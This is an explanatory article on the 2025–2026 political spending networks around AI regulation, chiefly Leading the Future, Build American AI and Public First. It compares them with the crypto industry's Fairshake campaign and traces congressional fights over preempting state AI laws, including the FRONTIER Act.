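# Critics of Build American AI and the political spending for AI regulation, 2025–2026

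## Build American AI and the crypto campaign it was compared to (August to November 2025)

Build American AI is a US nonprofit that campaigns for a single national AI policy that would override state AI laws. It started work in October 2025 as the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political spending network that AI investors and executives had launched that August with more than $100 million in pledges. Critics and reporters soon compared the network to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in the 2024 elections, which some of the same people had funded and run.

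Preemption is the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace state rules with federal ones, or it can bar states from regulating without setting any federal rules. A temporary bar is usually called a moratorium. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress has had to decide whether to preempt state laws many times over the past century as new technologies arrived.

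A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit advocacy organisation that may do some political work and generally need not disclose its donors. Americans call political money "dark" when its original donors stay hidden. A network with both a super PAC and a nonprofit can therefore accept money with or without disclosing who gave it.

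### The network and its money

According to Leading the Future's launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), its federal and state super PACs would spend for candidates who shared its agenda and against those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. Its 501(c)(4) groups would develop policy, score legislators' records, recruit supporters and answer hostile claims. The organization's leaders are Zac Moffatt, who founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

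The super PAC Leading the Future holds the main fund. Two affiliated super PACs do much of the campaigning, Think Big among Democrats and American Mission among Republicans, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the main fund sent each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike these three super PACs, Build American AI buys advertising about issues and does not back candidates.

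The network's own totals need some care, since "committed" money is a pledge and the later figures include affiliates. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects super PACs' accounts, give a smaller and firmer number. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) counted $75.1 million through the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all of it came from two sources. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The launch statement had also named the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the search company Perplexity as supporters. The Nation (2026)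 lists the network among OpenAI's own super PACs, which is a stronger claim than these figures support, since the Brockmans gave as individuals. Claypool also notes that OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics.

Build American AI's finances are harder to trace because it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in FEC data that the super PAC had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. By August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Other donors supplied most of that money unless the super PAC made up the difference in later transfers, which it would have to report.

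### The campaign for one national policy

In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported on the nonprofit and its plans to spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring. Moffatt and Vlasto said the group would promote what AI offers workers and communities and "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

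On 24 November the network announced a $10 million campaign to push Congress towards a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, lists television, digital and social media advertising, along with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. CNBC credited the campaign to Leading the Future, but the network's arm Build American AI carried it out, and that group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, spoke for the campaign. The announcement came six days after President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", while congressional Republicans were looking for a must-pass bill to attach preemption to and a draft executive order against state AI laws was circulating.

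The group's first argument is that complying with fifty sets of rules is a burden. In remarks carried by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that protecting people while fostering innovation is "very difficult" when states act "in piecemeal fashion". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the network's largest donor, has made the case at greater length. It counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year and objected that many would regulate how companies build models, whereas it thinks the law should target harmful uses. The firm argues that these compliance costs weigh most on startups, because large companies can keep pace more easily. It would have states police harmful conduct within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the national market to Congress.

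The second argument is competition with China. Speaking to Weigel (2025) for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Vlasto framed it as a question of whether the United States or China should control the transition to an AI economy. Leamer later gave a more specific version in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He accepts that American companies have the most capable models, but he fears that China will flood world markets with cheap models that are good enough, since a model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost would win most customers. On this view, the United States should spread its own AI as widely as it can, and strict domestic rules would get in the way. Leamer adds that such rules would entrench Anthropic, the AI developer that lobbies for them, because only Anthropic could navigate them. Anthropic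 was by then an opponent, having given money to the rival political network around Public First.

TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that Leamer supported overriding state laws even without new federal protections specific to AI. He argued that existing law on matters such as fraud already covers the harms to consumers.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one rulebook, but a strict federal law would end the patchwork as well as a permissive one. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was the network's first target, told CNBC that he too wanted a federal standard eventually, but objected to stopping the states before Congress had written it. The case for a light rulebook, or for none at first, rests on the claims about China and existing law. Build American AI's advertising was vague about how light the rules should be. One early advertisement, as Weigel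 describes it, told lawmakers to legislate AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. Some months later, Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever published concrete details of the national standard they wanted.

### How the Fairshake model worked

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, was the precedent. Its success in 2024 emboldened the people behind Leading the Future, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

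The model starts with a fund far larger than a single-industry committee normally has. Moore (2024) found that three crypto super PACs had put $120 million into the 2024 elections by late September, more than any outside groups except the main super PACs for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The fund also has to outlast the election, so that the threat remains when Congress votes. White, who writes a newsletter on the industry's political money, calculated that Fairshake carried over $64 million from 2024.

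Part of the fund goes toward publicly punishing a few opponents. Crypto super PACs spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. When Porter lost the primary and blamed an "onslaught of billionaires", a spokesperson for one of the committees thanked her for the credit, Fortune (2024) reported. Fairshake then spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.4 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri, and took partial credit for both defeats. Both representatives had voted against a bill to limit the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight of crypto, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

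The crypto industry's political committees reward allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $3.4 million to help John Curtis in Utah's Republican Senate primary, and Moore found that the industry's committees backed a mix of Republicans and Democrats across the key races. The aim is for politicians in either party to expect help if they support the industry and trouble if they criticize it.

Much smaller sums go to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys loyalty cheaply and raises the committee's success rate. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate for 2024 and cited it as proof of what voters wanted. But a committee can reach that rate while losing every race it spends heavily on. Suppose it spends $50,000 in each of 50 safe races and $10 million in each of five close ones, then wins all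 the safe races and loses all the close ones. It has won 91% of its races but spent 95% of its money on losing candidates. Fairshake did better than that in 2024, because it also won expensive races.

Ohio was the most important of them. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles much of the legislation that affects crypto. Defending American Jobs, a super PAC in the Fairshake network, spent $40.13 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

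It is unclear how much of that credit Fairshake deserved. Semafor points out that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC was spending heavily on the same side in several of Fairshake's other races, which makes it harder to tell what crypto money achieved. The effect is easier to judge in Ohio, where AIPAC did not spend against Brown. But Trump carried the state by about 11 points on the same day, and Brown, a Democrat, might well have lost even without the crypto industry's spending.

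For the model to work, though, lawmakers only have to believe that the money could end their careers. White traces much of these committees' leverage in Congress to that fear. When Brown ran again, he said in a statement that "cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy," which The Land, an Ohio news outlet, contrasted with his earlier approach. He won in 2026 despite the industry's money, which weakened the 2024 story. A politician may soften for many reasons, so one statement is little evidence of fear. But it is the kind of change the fund exists to produce, and it costs far less than another $40 million race.

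### Shared donors, staff and methods

The two networks have shared a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. White and Claypool both place the firm among the largest backers of crypto's 2024 campaign, but their figures for 2026 differ. White lists it, with the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, among Fairshake's top donors in both the 2024 and 2026 cycles, and credits it with $24 million for 2026. Claypool's table for 2026 shows no money from the firm to Fairshake and $50 million to Leading the Future, which Claypool interprets as a change of priorities.

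Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future and also speaks for Fairshake, is the clearest link between the staffs. Transformer describes Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief of global affairs, as the man often credited with designing the crypto strategy. Claypool cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane and Brockman helped start Leading the Future. Transformer also traced staff connections through Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm. Leamer was a vice president there, and Jill Barclay, Build American AI's president on paper, was a managing director. Barclay had also been treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto.

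Build American AI's counterpart in the crypto campaign is Stand With Crypto, rather than Fairshake. Coinbase created Stand With Crypto as a 501(c)(4), which graded candidates on their support for the industry and organised "crypto advocates" to contact Congress. It had no formal connection with Fairshake but often pursued the same goals. Build American AI sent candidates its own policy questionnaire, and by February 2026 it was advertising a list of 500,000 supporters. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) also traces this tactic to crypto. Transformer estimated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar a name. The people on the list are real, but their sign-ups may not reflect public support for the group's policies, since someone who answers an advertisement about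 beating China may have no view on preemption. Transformer adds that every policy group spins, including Public First Action.

The super PACs also followed the crypto campaign in running advertisements that did not directly mention their industry. An early advertisement from American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate, as a Trump conservative without directly mentioning AI, KION reported. The Nation criticized the AI lobby as a whole for filling primaries with advertisements on other subjects, paid for by committees whose names do not reveal their link to AI.

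### Public Citizen's charge

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants tighter limits on money in politics, objected to the super PAC Leading the Future within days of its launch. In *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, the group's co-president Lisa Gilbert called crypto's 2024 political strategy "successful moneyed corporate corruption" and said other technology companies had learned from it that big spending buys lax regulation. She was criticizing the super PAC and the rules that permit it. She was not writing about preemption, and Build American AI did not yet exist.

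Public Citizen later named this type of group "corporate supremacist" super PACs, which it defined as those that put the interests of a particular corporate sector above either major party or any candidate. Claypool, the research director who wrote the June 2026 report, applied the label to Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America, which online betting companies fund. Corporations had supplied 60% of Fairshake's money for the 2026 cycle, 67% of Leading the Future's and all of Win for America's.

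The label is an insult, but the description that goes with it is fairly accurate, and the committees' own words support it. Leading the Future writes on its website of "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates", with no mention of party. But committees for gun rights or abortion rights also put their cause above party, and few people call that corruption. Public Citizen's objection therefore has to rest on where the money comes from and what the donors stand to gain. By that test, Anthropic's political giving deserves scrutiny too, and Claypool does mention its $20 million pledge as corporate money that did not yet appear in FEC disclosures.

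### Early doubts about the comparison

Weigel, a political reporter at Semafor, questioned the Fairshake precedent as early as November 2025. Fairshake had fought for crypto, which only a small minority of Americans owned, while AI affects nearly everyone's work, children or electricity bill. Anger about AI was also growing faster than many in either party had expected. Polling for the public relations firm Edelman that month found that 32% of Americans were "confident" about AI and 17% wanted more of it in everyday life. Democrats had just won off-year elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI, and some prominent Trump supporters also opposed the industry.

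The difference matters because the crypto model depends on voters not caring much about the issue. Few voters in 2024 chose a senator for his views on stablecoins, so a lawmaker could give the industry what it wanted and lose almost no votes. When voters do care, giving in loses votes too, and a candidate under attack can campaign against the attacker, as Bores immediately did. He was far from leading a crowded primary field when Leading the Future singled him out, and Weigel judged that the attention had helped his campaign.

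## Opposition to overriding state AI laws (July 2025 to December 2026)

Build American AI campaigns for a federal override of state AI laws, which only Congress can enact. Before the group existed, Congress rejected one version, a moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn and in 2026. Officials from both parties opposed the 2025 proposals, which offered no federal rules in return. The opposition split over the 2026 proposals, which did include federal rules.

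### The two moratoriums of 2025

The first moratorium, which the House had approved for a ten-year term, failed in the Senate after state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties rallied against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Forty attorneys general had signed a letter in May. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, organised another from 17 governors in her party. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, also a Republican, argued that federalism should leave states free to try different rules.

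The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, both voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Fourteen months later they were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws.

The second attempt used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. This time President Trump publicly asked for preemption. On 25 November 2025 attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) counted signatories from 35 states and the District of Columbia, but the list in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General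 Opposes Federal Ban* has 32 states, the District and three territories. Republicans held the office in 11 of the 32 states, including Ohio, Tennessee and Louisiana. Two Republicans, from New Hampshire and Utah, led the letter with two Democrats, from New York and North Carolina.

The attorneys general argued that states were already dealing with harms that Congress had not addressed. They pointed to state laws against sexual deepfakes, deceptive practices aimed at voters, and software that landlords use to set rents. They warned that a broad federal bar would stop states from responding quickly to new problems, and asked Congress to develop federal regulation with the states.

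About 280 state legislators sent Congress a similar appeal. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, called the proposal a subsidy to Big Tech. These objections concerned preemption as a policy, not the groups advertising for it.

The attorneys general wrote one day after Leading the Future announced its $10 million campaign. The text of the defence bill that Congress released on 7 December did not include preemption. In a joint letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress and its allies credit the omission to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

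### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, analysed it the next day in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one created a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it moved to withhold broadband and other federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. It also directed the White House science office to recommend a preemption law to Congress, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026).

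Opponents had already won concessions in the final text. Compared with a leaked draft, it put more weight on working with Congress and said the administration would not seek to preempt state laws on children's safety or data centres. Mehta took this as a sign that the White House recognised how much political support those laws had.

Mehta still thought the order should have put the federal framework first instead of targeting state laws immediately and leaving the framework for later. Congress had spent more than 20 years on a comprehensive privacy law without passing one, so he thought states had good reason to doubt a promise of future legislation. He also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted the government to put speed first.

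Mehta still called preemption "a worthwhile goal", but he objected to a moratorium that came with only a promise of legislation. He wanted Congress to learn from what the states had tried, write a realistic federal law and attach preemption to it.

### The dispute over "development"

The White House issued its own legislative framework in spring 2026, and a draft bill followed in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June, joined by two more members from each party. The 269-page discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill, went to the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

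The draft offered states and safety groups more than either moratorium had. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, would have had to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. State attorneys general could have chosen to enforce the audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

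The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment: setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and judging whether it is safe enough to release. It exempted state laws of general application, such as a ban on fraud that covers everyone, and any law on activities that happen "upon or after" deployment, including the use of products built on a model.

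On 18 June, more than 100 organisations, including Public Citizen, large public-sector unions and child-safety groups, asked Congress to reject the draft. In the letter, Demand Progress and the other signatories argued that the distinction between development and deployment does not hold in practice. If a state forbids a chatbot from helping to build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model to refuse. Companies could therefore describe almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about its development. The signatories said the same of rules against AI that generates child sexual abuse material or denies people loans because of their race.

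The draft's wording does not support the broadest form of the argument. A law that forbids a chatbot from having sexual conversations with children applies when the company offers the chatbot to the public, even if the company has to retrain the model to comply. A civil-rights law that binds every lender is a law of general application. The signatories also listed state laws that require self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic rules before operating on public roads, but those laws govern the use of a product, which the draft would have left to the states.

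A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. The draft's definition of development clearly covered evaluating a model before release, so a state could not have required a company to test its chatbot for encouraging self-harm before launching it. The signatories pointed out that, by the sponsors' own account, the clause would have overridden California's laws on AI transparency and on tracing AI-generated content, which cover much more than catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also found that the clause could preempt the three state laws on frontier developers, passed by California, New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-authored.

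The signatories also argued that "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." A state attorney general with a small budget, they said, may drop a sound case against a very rich company if pursuing it means years of argument over the word "development". For evidence they cited a California child-safety bill, AB 1064, whose critics said it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate models. The letter attributes this tactic to industry, but its footnote cites a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The example shows that companies could make this argument, but not that any company has made it in court. Still, legal uncertainty favours the side that can afford to litigate, and Congress could have reduced it with a tighter definition.

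### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan largely did that seven weeks later. When they introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they dropped the general bar on rules about development. The bill would instead stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
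|---|---|---|
| State rules it would bar | Any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report safety incidents |
| Child-safety laws | Safe if they are general laws or apply from deployment onwards | Safe by express exception |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

The new bill also strengthened the federal powers offered in exchange for overriding state laws. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A final order could then last 90 days at a time. These powers partly answer the coalition's complaint that the June draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market.

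Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the changes and objected to others. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson, who also co-leads Public First, warned that the bill would leave a gap in oversight because it would displace state law immediately, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to establish themselves. Carson also objected that preemption would now be permanent, and ARI noted that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

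There would be a gap, although its length depends on the rule. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and arrange their first compliance audit, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the standards. General state laws on fraud or negligence would still apply in the meantime, but they do not require companies to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, which California has required of major developers since 2026.

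Existing state laws might survive that first year because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. But a company could reply that the same sentence forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them. Congress could settle the matter by starting preemption on the day the federal duties begin.

The bill has a second gap, which would not close with time. The federal duty to publish a safety framework covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, while the limit on state law covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A company that trained a dangerous model for less than $1 billion would therefore have no federal duty to publish a framework, and no state could impose a new one. The exemption is deliberate, and a supporter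 quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praises the bill for sparing smaller innovators federal red tape. That may justify exempting them from federal rules, but it does not explain why states should be unable to impose their own. As training gets cheaper, more capable models could fall below the spending threshold, which the bill would let the Commerce Department raise but not lower.

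Carson also questioned whether courts would keep the clause as narrow as its sponsors intend. Under the bill, states may still regulate how people use AI through consumer protection and civil-rights law, provided they impose no obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. Read with the rest of the section, that condition should matter only for catastrophic risk. A company could still cite it against a state rule on medical chatbots, and Carson feared that such challenges would hurt patients and consumers. The June dispute over development therefore continues on a much smaller scale.

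### What differing state laws cost

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both texts, contrasted the FRONTIER Act with a "fifty-state" patchwork in the announcement from Obernolte's office. Andreessen Horowitz's count of state bills overstates the problem, because most bills fail. States enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, according to CSIS, and many concern deepfakes or children's safety rather than how companies build models. Only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. The Demand Progress coalition says legislators deliberately harmonised the few regulatory laws that have passed.

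Mehta found little evidence by December 2025 that state laws were slowing AI development, but he expected their burden to grow. He pointed to privacy law as a precedent for what could happen with AI. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so states wrote their own laws on privacy and data breaches. The differences between those laws impose a significant compliance burden, which falls hardest on small businesses and startups.

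The cost is therefore reasonable to predict, but it only weakly justifies the urgency of the 2025 moratoriums. It is also a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act, because the companies most exposed to frontier-safety laws are large developers that can afford lawyers. A startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is more threatened by differing state rules on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, which the bill would leave in place.

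### Who would accept preemption

Few of the critics reject a national standard outright. The Demand Progress coalition comes closest to doing so. It wants federal minimum standards that states can add to, and says Congress has "no business" removing state laws until it offers far stronger protections in every area those laws cover. That condition allows a deal in principle, but no proposal so far comes close to meeting it.

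Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, did not sign the joint letter of November 2025 and wrote to Congress himself. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he threatened to go to court if Trump adopted the draft executive order. But he also said the best framework would preempt state authority in most areas, provided the federal standards were effective and state attorneys general could enforce them.

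Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because the clause would have kept states from making even light rules on transparency and evaluation. After the text changed, it called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Several AI safety organisations also became more supportive. Trahan's office collected their praise in *What They’re Saying*, a sponsor's selection that leaves out the bill's opponents, but many of the statements still include reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the revision but said important issues remained.

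Some of the bill's supporters therefore share ARI's complaint about timing. Neither ARI's statement nor the coalition's letter mentions Build American AI or Leading the Future. Both are about legislation, and their arguments do not depend on whether anyone spent money on advertising.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

Trahan had told reporters in June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

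Senators Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill's preemption was closer to that of the June draft or the FRONTIER Act.

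Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in place. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue under the new Congress but thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

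## The opposing money and the dispute over hidden donors (November 2025 to October 2026)

Most of the political money that AI companies and investors committed in 2025 supported light regulation. After Leading the Future launched, Meta set up its own super PACs, including one for California candidates who favoured lenient rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. In late November, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, announced a network called Public First to oppose this spending. They said it would support candidates who wanted AI safeguards.

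Carson said in a statement to the Washington Examiner for *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* that the year's failed attempts at preemption had "mobilized people and groups across the country". The founders hoped to raise $50 million, half of what Leading the Future had started with. Still, the blogger danieleth, who had expected the AI industry to match crypto's political dominance unless something changed, now thought the new network could push back successfully, according to *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

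### Structure and aims

Most of the network's money enters through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which passes some of it to three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan and mostly funds the other two. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found in FEC filings that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

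When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the nonprofit's name. So the public can see that Public First Action paid for a super PAC's advertisements, but not who gave money to Public First Action.

Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticised the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. He founded it in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. ARI is also a 501(c)(4), but it names supporters on its website, including the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving. It takes no money from for-profit corporations, while Public First Action has taken $40 million from one. The two organisations have separate funding rules, but ARI comments on AI bills while its president runs a political network that has taken money from a company those bills would regulate.

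When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation, it listed the priorities it shared with Public First Action: transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a strong federal framework. Both would oppose federal preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Carson took the same position in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), calling preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" once a comprehensive federal law exists.

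Both networks would therefore accept a federal law that overrides state laws. They disagree about how strong the federal law must be and whether the states should stop regulating before it exists. Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that his group did not oppose state laws either, and cited its support for the RAISE Act. The group supported the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had won changes that weakened the law's reporting requirements and penalties.

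### Anthropic's restricted gifts

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million on 12 February 2026, it said the money would support public education and promote safeguards, and it did not mention any limit on election spending. Reporters assumed there was none, as the title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) shows.

Two months later an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred use of the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed this only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. That law forbids federal contractors to contribute to parties, political committees or candidates for federal office. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in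 July 2025. The Washington Examiner had warned in 2025 that a contractor could evade the ban by giving to a nonprofit that funds super PACs. Craig Holman, a campaign finance lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the paper that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way".

Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. This time, Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction in the first paragraph of its announcement, saying that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". In April, the spokesperson had described the limit on the first gift more narrowly, in terms that would have let Public First Action spend the money on state races.

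The silence between February and April helped the network. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and that this could attract other donors and reassure politicians who favoured regulation. It also asked whether the network might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

Later fundraising mostly resolved that question. On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic had given nothing since February, so at least $60 million came from others. By Koltai's count, the nonprofit had sent its super PACs $24.3 million, less than half that amount, so it could have funded them without using Anthropic's money.

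The gifts can still help the election campaign indirectly. If Anthropic's money pays for polling and issue advertising that Public First Action would have bought anyway, the nonprofit can send more of its other money to super PACs. Issue advertising can also be hard to distinguish from election advertising. One of the nonprofit's advertisements said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the tax authorities would not necessarily treat the advertisement as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

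In mid-July, Public First Action announced a project that raises the same issue on a larger scale. The group planned to spend $15 million supporting Republicans who backed AI safeguards, beginning with more than $7 million in advertising, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The first advertisements featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Later ones would support members who had helped keep preemption out of the annual defence bill. The project also paid for polling of conservatives' attitudes to AI. Anthropic's restriction would let its money fund the polling, but advertisements that praise a politician before an election are harder to classify.

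### Amodei and other individual donors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May, which the committee could spend on elections. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that five other Anthropic employees gave a combined total of more than $2 million. Most of this went to Jobs and Democracy, which was then supporting Alex Bores in New York. Public First PAC raised $3.4 million in the second quarter and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy.

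These were personal gifts, like the Brockmans' to Leading the Future. Anyone who calls Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC on that basis would have to call Public First PAC an Anthropic super PAC too. Anthropic itself gave money to a political nonprofit and announced it, while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that gives directly to candidates in both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps each employee's contributions at $5,000 a year.

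Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a site that tracks political money, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That overstates the company's share, since its $40 million is less than half of the $100 million or more that Public First Action had raised by late July. If the restriction holds, none of Anthropic's money reached the super PACs. But Anthropic's staff gave about $3.2 million of the $4.3 million that Citation Needed lists from donors who gave to the super PACs under their own names.

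### The regulatory capture charge

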